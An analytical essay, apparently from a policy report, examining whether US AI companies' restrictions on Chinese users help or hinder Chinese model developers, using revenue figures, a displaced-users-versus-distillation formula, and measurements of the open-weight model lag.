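1. Users whom American companies turn away move to Chinese products.
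2. The companies behind those products record what the users do.
3. The records improve Chinese models, and better models attract more users.
4. American developers lose the same records and the same revenue.

### Where the displaced users went

OpenAI began blocking API traffic from China on July 9, 2024, and Chinese companies were competing for its customers before then. Fan and Cheng (2024) report in *US firm's AI tech ban set to inspire homegrown innovation* that Baidu offered 50 million free tokens and free help adapting its Ernie model. Alibaba offered 22 million tokens, Zhipu offered 150 million with training and consulting, and the start-up 01.AI offered to replace OpenAI's models at half the price. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, said in a video that the block would speed up China's AI industry and "might not be a bad thing after all".

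Anthropic's ownership ban in September 2025 set off a smaller round of offers. Within hours, Zhipu released a kit for moving software from Claude to GLM-4.5, offered 20 million free tokens, and promised three times the throughput of Claude's basic tier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI*. Alibaba promoted Qwen-plus to the same customers, according to Notebookcheck's *Anthropic blocks Chinese owned firms from using Claude models under new terms*. Zhipu's free tokens were a modest offer, since a request late in a long coding session can run to 100,000 tokens and 20 million would cover about 200 such requests.

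The offers show that Chinese companies wanted these customers, but not how many accepted. Zhipu's revenue gives a rough indication. In the first half of 2025, a year after its offer to OpenAI's users, Zhipu earned only 29.1 million yuan (about $4 million) from its API and developer platform, according to 李 (2026), in *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%*. Free tokens and low prices would make revenue understate usage, but OpenAI's former customers had clearly not brought Zhipu much revenue.

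In the first half of 2026 the same line of business brought in 825 million yuan, 28 times as much. Anthropic's ban came between the two periods, but so did the release of several better GLM models. Zhipu also roughly doubled its average API price after January while usage of its platform rose more than fortyfold, so discounts alone don't explain the growth. Better models would explain it, but so would a shortage of alternatives if Claude had become harder to get.

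Moonshot's growth is weaker evidence of displacement, because much of it came from abroad, where most of its customers could have bought Claude. *Kimi估值升至315亿美元 ARR突破3亿美元 API收入增长400%* (李, 2026) reports that the API brought in more than 70% of Moonshot's revenue by June 2026, and quotes a Moonshot executive as saying that the number of paying users overseas had grown by 400%.

The consumer apps are much larger. In September 2026, ByteDance's Doubao had 419 million monthly users, Qwen had 158 million and DeepSeek had 123 million, according to data from the research firm QuestMobile reported by 杨 (2026) in *QuestMobile发布Q3中国AI应用市场发展报告*. Many people use more than one app, so the figures can't be added together. Hardly any of these people were displaced, since ChatGPT never opened in mainland China and most of them had never used it.

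Some of the users with the most to lose did not switch developers. Engineers at Ant and ByteDance were still using Claude ten months after the ban, and others went to resellers. The users who switched were probably those who found a Chinese model good enough. Users with the hardest problems, whose usage records are the most valuable, had the strongest reason to get around the restrictions.

### What Chinese companies can record

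A developer gets no usage data from customers who download its weights or have the model installed on private servers. In early 2025, Zhipu earned most of its revenue from such installations. Over the next year, the share of its revenue from its API and platform rose from 15.2% to 86.5%, while revenue from installations fell by more than half. Far more of its customers' work now passes through servers where Zhipu can keep a copy.

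It is harder to establish whether Chinese companies train on those copies. The best public evidence that they do is Anthropic's accusation that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi fed their own customers' conversations into Claude to make training examples. Big business customers usually have the bargaining power to forbid training on their data. Zhipu's ten largest users made 98 times as many calls a day in August as in January. Calls on the platform as a whole rose more slowly, so a growing share of its traffic may come from companies that can set such terms.

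The records also vary in value. Doubao's users opened the app 72 times on average in September and spent 132.5 minutes in it, which is less than two minutes a visit. A developer learns much less from a short question about a recipe than from a coding session in which tests pass or fail. Records from office software are closer in value to those from coding, because the software carries out tasks inside people's documents and messages and can record whether the work was finished. QuestMobile counted 142 million monthly users of AI office software in September, and WorkBuddy, the largest of these products, had 32 million.

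### Whether user data improves the models

*Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage*, by the economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright (2023), uses a formal model to study when a company gains a lasting advantage by learning from its customers. The model separates two kinds of learning. In across-user learning, a company pools data from all its customers, so one person's use improves the product for everyone. In within-user learning, the product improves for each customer the more that customer uses it.

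Both kinds of learning could apply to a programmer who loses access to Claude and switches to GLM. If Zhipu trains GLM on her corrections, this across-user learning helps Zhipu compete for everyone else. If GLM's coding tool stores information about how her projects work, this within-user learning does little for Zhipu's next model, but it gives her a reason to stay with GLM if Anthropic ever restores her access.

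In the model, a company's advantage depends partly on the shape of its learning curve and on how much data it already has. As a hypothetical example, suppose that every doubling of a developer's records cuts the share of tasks its model fails by 10%, and that 20 million new records arrive from displaced users:

| Developer | Records before | Records after | Fall in failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
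| Large | 100 million | 120 million | 3% |
| Small | 1 million | 21 million | 37% |

The same users help a small developer far more than a large one. Anthropic's ban could therefore have mattered a good deal to Zhipu's coding business, which was tiny in September 2025, even if the extra records would have made almost no difference to ByteDance. The table assumes that the new records cover new problems. The gain shrinks when they repeat old ones, as happened in the OpenThoughts-Agent experiments.

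Hagiu and Wright argue in *Data-enabled learning* that learning from data does not always create network effects, where each new user makes a product more valuable to the others. When it does, they write, those effects are usually weaker than ordinary ones and lock customers in less. In *When Data Creates Competitive Advantage*, they told managers that people usually "grossly overestimate the advantage that data confers". That advice predates ChatGPT, though. Today's developers can do more with a conversation than older software companies could, such as turning a real bug report into a practice task with tests.

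No published study seems to have measured how much user records add to a current frontier model. One partial clue is Zhipu's report that GLM-5.3 finished over 50% more coding tasks from start to finish than GLM-5.2, which had the same architecture and size. Zhipu attributes the gain to expanded reinforcement learning and more practice environments for long tasks. The gain shows how much post-training material can matter, but Zhipu did not attribute it to customers' records, and Anthropic says Zhipu had Claude write some of its training tasks.

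The market evidence mostly shows better models attracting more users, rather than the reverse. Moonshot's annualised revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) rose from $300 million in June 2026 to more than $1 billion in August. NDTV Profit's *China AI Star Moonshot Eyes $2 Billion Annualized Sales In 2026* (2026) attributes the increase to the release of Kimi K3 in July. Data from customers who arrived in August can't have helped train K3, but it may help train its successor.

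DeepSeek's app lost a fifth of its users in the year to June, according to CIW's *China's AI app market has one leader and one stalled challenger* (2026), but DeepSeek kept releasing models that American companies wanted to use. Doubao, which has by far the most users, accounted for nearly two-thirds of the market's growth between March and June. A data advantage could explain Doubao's growth, but so could ByteDance's ability to advertise it on Douyin, the company's popular video app.

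### What the revenue buys

Revenue from customers helps a developer whatever happens to their data, but so far it pays for only a small part of the research. Zhipu's API business had sales of 825 million yuan in the first half of 2026 at a gross margin of 24.6%, which left about 200 million yuan after the cost of serving customers. Zhipu spent more than ten times that, 2.13 billion yuan, on research and development in the same period.

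Investors paid for the rest. Zhipu's share sale in July raised more than twelve times what the company spent on research in the first half of the year. Rapid revenue growth presumably made those shares easier to sell, so a customer who switches to Zhipu after losing access to US models may help it more by raising its share price than by paying for a subscription.

Serving each new customer also takes chips. Zhipu's cost of sales rose more than sevenfold to 702 million yuan, mostly because it paid more for computing services. A developer short of advanced chips has to choose between serving customers and training its next model, unless it can serve customers on Chinese chips less suited to training. Zhipu says it is moving more of the work of serving customers to Chinese chips.

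### What American developers gave up

Moving a customer from Claude to a Chinese model has opposite effects on revenue and on data. Anthropic put its loss from the ownership ban in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. GLM and Kimi cost about a twentieth as much per token as Anthropic's latest models, according to Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions*. If customers moved $300 million of Claude work to models at that price, the Chinese developers would receive about $15 million. The true figure would be higher because people use more when prices are lower, but most of the $300 million would no longer be spent on AI models.

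When business customers switch to another developer, all of their usage records would go with them. A Chinese developer with looser terms could train on those records, whereas Anthropic's contracts with business customers forbid it from doing so, so the Chinese side probably gains more than the American side loses.

Three of the leading Chinese start-ups are still small by American standards. In August 2026 Zhipu had annualised revenue of $1.6 billion, Moonshot $1 billion and MiniMax $800 million. Their total is about 3% of the $105 billion that Anthropic and OpenAI together had reached by the middle of the year. This comparison leaves out Alibaba and ByteDance, which sell AI inside much larger businesses. The revenue Anthropic turned away in 2025 now equals about half a percent of its sales, though it was a much larger share at the time.

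American companies probably couldn't have served the hundreds of millions of people who use Doubao, at least not on terms the companies would accept. If they could have, those users would be the bigger loss. Graylin and Rosenwasser point out that a company serving the Chinese public must register with the internet regulator and is legally responsible for its training data and its model's answers. An American company would have had to censor its chatbot and answer to the Chinese state for the data it collected. Beijing has also been tightening its control of data, and the export controls it proposed in October 2026 cover some AI training data.

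Before July 2024, OpenAI had one group of mainland Chinese customers, start-ups that built applications on its API. Until September 2025, Anthropic served the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies, and neither the US nor the Chinese government stopped it. The argument that US developers lose data by restricting access is strongest for these customers and weakest for the Chinese public, because the Chinese government would have kept the public from using American chatbots anyway.

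### Google's departure from China

China has lost a leading American information service before. In January 2010 Google announced that it would stop censoring search results on its Chinese site, and by the end of June people in China could not reach some of its main services. The government blocked Google much more completely in 2014. Baidu, which already had the largest share of Chinese searches, lost its strongest rival.

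Google lost an estimated $32.5 billion in search revenue between 2013 and 2019, or about $4.6 billion a year, according to 2020 testimony to the Senate Finance Committee. Any such estimate depends on a guess about how much of the market Google would have kept against Baidu under Chinese censorship.

Researchers have found harm to Chinese users as well. *Information Accessibility and Knowledge Creation* compares economists in mainland China with those in neighbouring regions before and after Google withdrew. The mainland economists produced about 28% less research after the withdrawal, and their citations fell by 30%. That is a surprisingly large effect for one search engine, though economists may depend on foreign literature more than most people do.

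Zheng and Wang (2020), in *Shadow of the great firewall*, studied the 2014 block by comparing patents from China with a matched set from nearby regions. They found that after the block, inventors in China drew less on technologies and ways of thinking far from their own.

These findings support the case for restriction more than the case against it. If losing Google made Chinese researchers less productive, losing Claude might do the same to Chinese engineers. But a programmer without Claude can turn to GLM or Kimi, which are close to the American models at many tasks, whereas the results for Google suggest that Baidu was a poor substitute for finding foreign research.

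Neither study measured whether Baidu's search engine improved after it gained Google's former users. Its later record gives little evidence that it did. Baidu kept most of the Chinese market for years but never became a serious rival to Google abroad. Chinese AI developers have advantages that Baidu lacked, since they can train on American models' answers and they give away weights that anyone in the world can run.

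### Customers outside China

The June 2026 order to Anthropic turned away customers in allied countries and the United States, and the argument about displaced users applies more simply to them. On June 13, a day after the order, Zhipu released GLM-5.2 under a licence that let any company download it and run it on its own hardware. On June 14, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Qwen. The Japanese lab Sakana advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, urged its customers to use open-weight models to control their own fate.

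Graylin and Rosenwasser treat the first three announcements as responses to the order. The marketing surely was a response, but a model like GLM-5.2 takes too long to train for the model itself to have been one. The order gave Zhipu a better sales pitch for a product that was nearly ready.

In the last week of June, customers of the routing service OpenRouter used 25 trillion tokens on Chinese models, more than double the figure at the end of May and 78% more than they used on American models. Nikkei Asia linked the surge partly to the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But Chinese models had already overtaken American ones several times since February, and price was an obvious reason. Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, moved much of its work to GLM and Kimi because of rising fees, and its chief executive said this and other steps had cut its AI spending nearly in half.

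Token counts also exaggerate the shift in spending. If tokens from Chinese models cost a twentieth as much as tokens from American ones, the 25 trillion would have accounted for about 8% of spending on OpenRouter that week. The true share was probably higher, since many American models are cheaper than Claude's latest. OpenRouter's customers are mostly engineers who like to switch between models, and its figures exclude purchases made elsewhere, such as a bank buying Claude through Amazon.

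Chinese models began spreading before these access restrictions. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Policies Unintentionally Accelerated China's Open AI Ecosystems*, found that after the major chip controls, Chinese developers increased their activity around open language models much more than American developers did. Chinese models then spread through open-source communities and scientific research, including research by American companies, although those companies' patents rarely mention them. The study covers chip controls, so it can't show the effect of closing accounts. Singapore's national model and K2-Think from the United Arab Emirates now build on Qwen, although OpenAI serves Singapore.

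Foreign customers who run the weights themselves give Chinese developers no data, and those who use the models through an American cloud company leave their records with that company. Moonshot can still earn money from such customers through Kimi K3's licence, which requires a company whose revenue passes $20 million over 12 months to sign a separate agreement before it sells access to the model. NDTV Profit reported that Moonshot was in talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google for a 30% share of revenue.

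### Beijing's limits on its own best models

While foreign customers were looking for models that Washington couldn't cut off access to, Beijing began considering limits on foreign access to Chinese ones. In June and July 2026 the commerce ministry led meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about restricting China's most advanced models, including open-weight and unreleased ones, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*. Officials also discussed making the theft of AI technology an offence under national security law. Two people familiar with the talks said the authorities feared that Washington would use Mythos against Chinese software.

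China's Ministry of Commerce issued a formal proposal on October 16. Its *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) opened a draft list of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to comment until November 15. Exporters must already register with the ministry before they sell a listed technology to a foreign buyer or license it for use abroad. The controls do not cover work already in the public domain through open release or published papers.

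According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a developer would need a licence to export the weights and core technology of a model that was trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's top ten on measures such as performance or usage. No Chinese model released by October 20 had reached the first threshold, and the largest training runs used about a fifth of that amount. Four models had passed the second, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max. The top-ten test is vague enough to cover many more.

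The draft rule would not end the open release of models. The government plans streamlined procedures for open-source technology, including automatic licences, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). In ChinaTalk's view, the exemption for published work gives developers a reason to release large models before the rule becomes final. But models keep growing, and in September Alibaba announced plans for some with 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

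Ding and Anderson reported in November, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, that Alibaba had since released its newest flagship Qwen model without the weights. Concern about hacking may explain this, as may a wish to charge for access. The export controls were still only a proposal on December 3, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026).

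The draft would restrict the export of weights but not online use. This may affect who receives user data, which Beijing did not mention in its stated reasons. If fewer weights are available, some foreign customers will use the Chinese developers' own services instead, and the developers will have a record of their work. Others chose Chinese models because nobody could switch them off, and they would lose their main reason to prefer GLM to Claude.

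### Selling widely or holding back

In *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* (2026), Mark Jamison of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, sees Beijing's plans as an opportunity for the United States. He argues that blocking legitimate foreign customers sends their business to competitors, who keep it once they have built an alternative. He thinks AI is especially prone to this because each user supplies data and feedback, and because other companies build software and skills around the models people already use.

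The argument about software and skills is stronger, because a company that has trained its staff on Claude and connected it to its systems has practical reasons to stay, whether or not Anthropic learns anything from its prompts. The June shutdown hurt American developers in this way, by making foreign customers wonder whether a product they relied on would still work the next day.

Jamison makes exceptions for military uses and for adversarial governments, and he distinguishes denying advanced capabilities to strategic rivals from limiting everyone else's access. His argument therefore mostly concerns customers in places like Brazil and Japan, and is little support for Anthropic readmitting Alibaba.

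Anthropic defends its restrictions by warning that Chinese-controlled companies could use Claude to build applications that end up serving "adversarial military and intelligence services", RTÉ reported. That concern still holds if the restrictions send subscribers to Zhipu, because a working cyberweapon could do far more damage than Zhipu's extra revenue. The concern is weaker where a Chinese model would do the job almost as well. For example, a Kimi user who Anthropic thought was probably linked to the Chinese military could ask for help analysing surveillance footage without an American account.

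The two positions conflict most directly over Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. OpenAI and Google sell to some of these subsidiaries in Singapore, so they keep the revenue and can monitor the traffic. Anthropic refuses them all, yet by the middle of 2026 its annualised revenue was $25 billion higher than OpenAI's. These customers are a small part of either company's market, so the comparison can't show that Anthropic lost nothing by refusing them, only that it could afford to.

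## Does restricting access slow Chinese developers or speed them up?

When an American company closes accounts in China, it affects its Chinese rivals in two opposite ways. Some users take their work to Zhipu or Alibaba, which can then learn from the records of that work. Other users were collecting the American model's answers for those same developers, who lose that supply. A simple formula can be used to compare the two effects.

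### Displaced users against blocked collection

Let N be the number of ordinary users in China who would choose American models if they could, and d the share of them who move to Chinese products when they can't. Let X be the number of exchanges that rival developers would collect without the restriction, and b the share of those that the restriction blocks. Write u for the value to a Chinese developer of one user's records, and e for the value of one collected exchange. The restriction speeds up Chinese developers if:

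d × N × u > b × X × e

If there are 10 million ordinary users and half of them switch to Chinese models, Chinese developers gain the records of 5 million users. If rivals collected 200 million exchanges, close to the total Anthropic has counted, and the restriction blocks a quarter of them, those developers lose 50 million exchanges. They gain overall only if one user's records are worth more than ten exchanges. The numbers in this example are invented, except for the 200 million.

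The average displaced user's records may not be worth ten exchanges, even though a busy programmer can send that many requests in an hour. The answers in those records come from the Chinese developer's own model, and most people don't write code for a living. Suppose a heavy programming user's records are worth 100 exchanges and anyone else's are worth one. If 2% of displaced users are heavy programmers, the average is about 3, and the restriction slows Chinese developers. If 10% are, the average is about 11, and it speeds them up. Nobody has published the real share, but it is probably low, because engineers with hard problems have the most reason to find a way back to Claude.

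The result also depends heavily on how many users move and how much collection stops:

| Ordinary users who move | Exchanges blocked | Chinese developers gain if one user's records are worth more than |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 2 exchanges |
| 50% | 25% | 10 exchanges |
| 50% | 75% | 30 exchanges |
| 10% | 25% | 50 exchanges |
| 10% | 75% | 150 exchanges |

The policy in the top row is the worst for the United States. It turns away half the ordinary users but barely affects collectors, so Chinese developers gain even if a user's records are worth very little.

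### Why ordinary users are easier to stop than collectors

Many access rules deter casual users more than people who collect model outputs as training data. Suppose a new check adds $50 in money and effort to opening an account. A hobbyist who wants to try Claude for a month will probably give up. A collector can spread the $50 over everything the account produces. The operators whom Anthropic linked to Alibaba in June averaged about 1,150 exchanges per account, so the check would add about 4 cents per exchange.

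Collectors can also replace banned accounts. Anthropic described a reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, replaced those the company banned, and mixed collection with unrelated customers' requests. The Atlantic Council makes a similar point about rules that name countries and companies, which can miss new subsidiaries. It suggests also tracking people, including the officers and owners of restricted companies, who tend to reappear at new ones. That might catch more collectors without turning away more ordinary users such as web designers.

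Blocking a quarter of the exchanges may also reduce their total value to a developer by much less than a quarter. A developer that can collect 150 million exchanges instead of 200 million will drop the least useful requests. Since ten or twenty thousand good examples can greatly improve a model at one kind of work, the damage probably stays small until a provider blocks nearly everything.

Resellers make matters worse because their logs contain real requests together with Claude's answers. The formula counts users who move to Chinese products, but not those who pay a reseller to reach Claude. If 1% of the 10 million users went to resellers that sell their logs, and each left 1,000 exchanges a year, the logs would hold 100 million exchanges, twice as many as the restriction blocked in the first example. The restriction wouldn't be responsible for all of them, since some people would use resellers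 anyway for the low prices.

Some measures avoid this problem because they change the answers a model gives instead of restricting who can use it. When a provider hides a model's reasoning, every exchange that a rival collects becomes less valuable, while a programmer who only wants working code loses little. In the formula, e falls while d stays at zero. But if the provider starts to degrade answers for customers it merely suspects, some honest customers will leave too.

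### What the formula leaves out

Restrictions could speed up Chinese developers by sending them customers who would otherwise pay for US models. So far this revenue is small compared with what Zhipu spends on research, although growing sales also help it raise money from investors.

But serving 5 million new users would tie up chips that a Chinese developer needs for training, while collecting an exchange takes almost no computing power. A developer short of chips would therefore rather have a collected exchange than a new user, even if both provided equally valuable training data.

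The formula also leaves out the engineers who build Chinese models. If Claude lets 1,000 of them do what 1,100 could do with a Chinese model, losing Claude is like losing 100 engineers. The loss shrinks as Chinese models improve. An engineer using a model three months behind Claude has roughly the Claude of three months ago. In practice, engineers at ByteDance and Ant kept using the current Claude. But the loss could grow. In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, expects the leading companies to gain more and more from using their best models in their own research.

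Losing access to Claude's answers affects a developer's next round of post-training. The benefit from user records comes later, because they build up over several releases and take time to turn into practice tasks. A restriction could therefore slow Chinese developers for a year and help them after that, and someone who looked only at the first year would judge it a success.

### The delays at Zhipu and Moonshot

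The most direct evidence of a slowdown is a late November 2026 Reuters story, published in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Two people familiar with Zhipu said the company had planned to release GLM-5.5 that month but missed the date. The model has roughly 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the one Zhipu was selling. One of them said increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason for the delay.

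The same person said that Zhipu had hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, but that the new US rule on rented computing power could delay it to the first quarter of 2027 or later. The rule can't explain the earlier delay of about a month, because it took effect on November 19, when a model due that month should have been nearly finished. Safeguards on the answers may explain part of that earlier delay. The rule would account for any further delay, which was still a forecast.

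The evidence on Moonshot is also mixed. A person with knowledge of the company told Reuters that safeguards had slowed its development by making it much harder to get training data from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Moonshot had started distilling Google's and Meta's models instead.

The larger delay would come from the computing rule, which is separate from the restrictions on Claude accounts. Moonshot has released a major model about every six months since July 2025, and it expects the interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses overseas computing power entirely. The person estimated that Kimi K4 could slip to around the middle of 2027 and said that capacity in China could not fill the gap. Moonshot has been trying to rent more computing power in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about training on their processors. The Information reported that it also scrapped a $150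 million deal to use Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre.

The sources were all anonymous, and neither company answered Reuters. A lab that is running late has an obvious reason to blame Washington. But an insider gains little by admitting that the company distils American models, especially at Moonshot, which has publicly credited K3's performance to its own research. The sources' account also fits Anthropic's report that safeguards had driven Zhipu from Fable to less protected models. A developer that can switch to another model loses time but can still get some training data.

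If the story is right, the measures that worked were the safeguards on answers: hidden reasoning, classifiers and bans on groups of linked accounts. The story is not evidence that keeping ordinary Chinese programmers off Claude slowed anyone down.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects limits on distillation to show first in minor releases. He told Feng that limits on overseas computing power would have a major effect on the large pretraining runs behind flagship models. Distillation safeguards reportedly delayed GLM-5.5, which is a flagship, but this is consistent with Chan's view because flagships also go through post-training, so both limits can affect them.

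Chan expects the gap with the leading American models to widen in the near term. He also thinks that the move to Chinese chips could eventually leave the industry less vulnerable, and that developers who have already adapted to those chips will have a head start. Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use its Ascend processors. The consultant Paul Triolo called 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether such systems can sustain long training runs. As in the argument about displaced users, restricting chips can hurt Chinese developers now but also create a competitor to the restricted product.

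### How far behind Chinese models are

If restrictions had a large effect, it should show in how far Chinese models trail American ones. Researchers usually measure this gap as the time between an American model first reaching a given score on a set of tests and a Chinese model matching it.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Raschka (2026) measured how far open-weight models trailed the frontier on December 3, using an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time. The best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and Claude Fable 5.2 had since raised the top score to 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

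Other measures put the lag at three to ten months. In an October 2026 comparison of hacking ability, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open model was Zhipu's GLM-5.3, which trailed by six to seven months. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking tasks for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, compared models by the length of task they can finish half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. A forum analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, compared 17 tests and separated those with public questions from those with private ones.

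| What the tests cover | Source | Published | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | Raschka | December 2026 | 3 |
| General ability | Epoch AI | May 2026 | 4 |
| Length of task | Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | September 2026 | 4.4 |
| Hacking | AISI | July 2026 | 4 to 7 |
| Hacking | Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 |
| Judging furniture assembly from photos | Epoch AI | September 2026 | About 7 |
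| Tests with public questions | *How far behind are open models?* | 2026 | 4 to 6 |
| Tests with private questions | *How far behind are open models?* | 2026 | 8 to 10 |

The last two rows suggest that developers of open models prepare for well-known tests. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, suspects that Chinese labs focus on benchmarks slightly more than the leading American labs do, because they want customers to see them as close behind. He still considers the models strong, but he finds that in use they struggle more with very long sessions. He expects them to have trouble keeping up in fields such as law and accounting, where training material is private.

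These figures cover open-weight models, which overlap largely but not completely with Chinese models. Alibaba kept back the weights of its newest flagship, so the best Chinese model may be closer to the American frontier than the best open one. American companies also have unreleased models, so the true lag is longer than outsiders can measure. In a broader comparison, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

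The lag has mostly shrunk since the end of 2024. On Raschka's index, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on November 4. yaroslavvb's tracker in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses a related index, shows that the lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and was 3.4 months for GLM-5.2 in June 2026. On hacking, AISI measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025 and now measures four to seven.

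Estimates of the lag after R1 differ. *How far behind are open models?* finds that it was smallest in January 2025, when R1 came out. Epoch AI's estimate for open models rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026, a change too small to mean much. The lag has clearly shrunk since late 2024 on the general public tests, but the claim that it has shrunk steadily since early 2025 depends on the choice of test.

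### Why the gap can't identify the cause

The best Chinese models are now closer to the American ones than they were at the end of 2024, even though OpenAI cut off API traffic from China in July 2024 and Anthropic banned Chinese-owned companies in September 2025. Critics could argue that the restrictions helped Chinese developers by sending users to Zhipu. Defenders can reply that the gap may have narrowed because the restrictions failed to stop Chinese developers from collecting data from American models. In September Anthropic linked nearly 200 million exchanges to Chinese developers despite the bans.

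The effect of the restrictions depends on how far behind US models Chinese models would be without them. Given a measured lag of three months, the restrictions have slowed Chinese developers by a month if the lag would otherwise be two months, but sped them up by a month if it would otherwise be four.

Other developments also make it hard to isolate the effect of the restrictions. The sharpest change in yaroslavvb's series came in early 2025, just after Chinese labs had learned to train reasoning models like OpenAI's o1. Ho notes that several labs followed o1 within months, some with several times less computing power. He guesses that computing power explains most of the pattern. Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on it in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, but Ho thinks the overall ratio between the US and China has stayed roughly stable, and so the gap in ability has too.

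American release dates also affect the figure. Kimi K3.1 Pro went from 64 days behind on November 4 to 93 days behind on December 3 only because 29 days passed. If Moonshot had released a new model on December 2, the figure might have been a month lower. One month's figure therefore can't confirm or refute the delays that Reuters described.

Those delays seem at odds with the K3.1 Pro result. Moonshot was supposedly struggling to collect data, yet that same month it published the strongest open model in the world, with a shorter lag than K3 had. Moonshot may have collected most of the data for K3.1 Pro before the safeguards improved. Anthropic introduced its limit on editing conversations with Fable 5.1, only about two months before K3.1 Pro. Or Moonshot may have needed Claude's answers less than its own staff believed. The next few minor releases from Moonshot and Zhipu should help decide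 between these explanations, since Chan expects safeguards to affect minor releases first.

### Open-source activity after the chip controls

The best attempt so far to isolate the effect of a restriction concerns chips. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, by Jin and colleagues, examines four policy dates: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which subsidised American chipmaking, and the export controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. The study counts how often developers on GitHub "forked" software projects, which means copying a project into one's own account, usually to use or change it.

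Jin and colleagues compared forks in the weeks before and after each date, by Chinese and American developers, and of projects related to large language models and all other projects. If Chinese developers had become more active in general, their forks of the other projects should have risen too, and if interest in language models had grown worldwide, American forks should also have risen.

After the four dates, weekly forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project among developers classified as Chinese and by 0.012 among those classified as American. The difference of 0.131 is about one extra fork a week for every eight projects. It was largest around the export controls, as one would expect if developers were responding to the restrictions.

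The study's weak point is how it tells Chinese developers from American ones. GitHub records don't give a developer's country, so Jin and colleagues counted forks made up to hour 17 of the day as Chinese and later ones as American. GitHub keeps its records in Coordinated Universal Time. If the study used that clock, it counted a New Yorker's 10 a.m. fork as Chinese, along with nearly all forks made during working hours in Europe and India. The "Chinese" rise may therefore be a rise across much of the world outside the American afternoon and evening.

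The timing is also a problem, because DeepSeek released V3 in late December 2024, less than four weeks after the last of the controls. Jin and colleagues followed activity for five weeks around the date of each control, so the last period probably includes a burst of interest in V3 that was unrelated to the controls. Comparing language-model projects with other projects doesn't remove this effect, because V3 is a language model.

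Jin and colleagues also found that after October 2022 Chinese researchers published more, relative to Americans, on ways to train and run models with less computing power. This is plausible, and such research would speed up a developer short of chips. But the chart compares numbers of papers rather than shares, so the general growth of Chinese AI research would also raise the Chinese count relative to the American one.

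Even if every number is right, a fork shows interest rather than ability. A student in Wuhan who copies Meta's Llama raises the count without contributing to Zhipu's next model. Jin and colleagues claim only that the controls and the activity were correlated. Nobody has done a comparable study around July 2024 or September 2025, when American companies closed accounts, but it would be possible. The same GitHub records cover those dates, and a researcher could use the locations that some developers list on their profiles instead of inferring location from the time of their activity.

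### How much of China's progress rests on distillation

The right-hand side of the formula matters only if collected exchanges help Chinese developers a great deal, and the two sides disagree most about whether they do. Anthropic wrote in February that the rapid advances of Chinese labs "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". It made this claim while arguing for chip controls. The controls would look ineffective if Chinese labs were advancing through their own ingenuity despite a shortage of chips, but not if they were advancing by copying. In September the three American agencies went further and called distillation the core of the companies' strategy. Neither Anthropic nor the agencies have published an estimate of how much worse the Chinese models would be without distillation.

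Moonshot credits Kimi K3's gains to its architecture instead. Huang Zhenxin, who runs its business with corporate customers, gave reporters the details on July 21, 2026. UDN's *Kimi K3遭控蒸餾Claude 月之暗面：性能源自三大自研技術* lists the three techniques he named:

- A new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training. Huang said it gets as much out of 20 trillion tokens of text as would otherwise take 40 trillion.
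- A form of "linear attention", which lets the model handle ten times as much text for ten times the cost. In ordinary attention the model compares every token with every other, so ten times the text means a hundred times as many comparisons.
- A new way to pass information between the model's layers, which he said makes it 25% more efficient to run.

According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, K3 is built on two architectural changes, one to attention and one to the connections between layers. Together, the changes let K3 make about 2.5 times better use of added scale than K2 did, according to Moonshot's figures in Li (2026), *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*. Moonshot has published K3's weights and a technical report, so other researchers can examine the architecture, but they can't examine the training data, which is the part in dispute.

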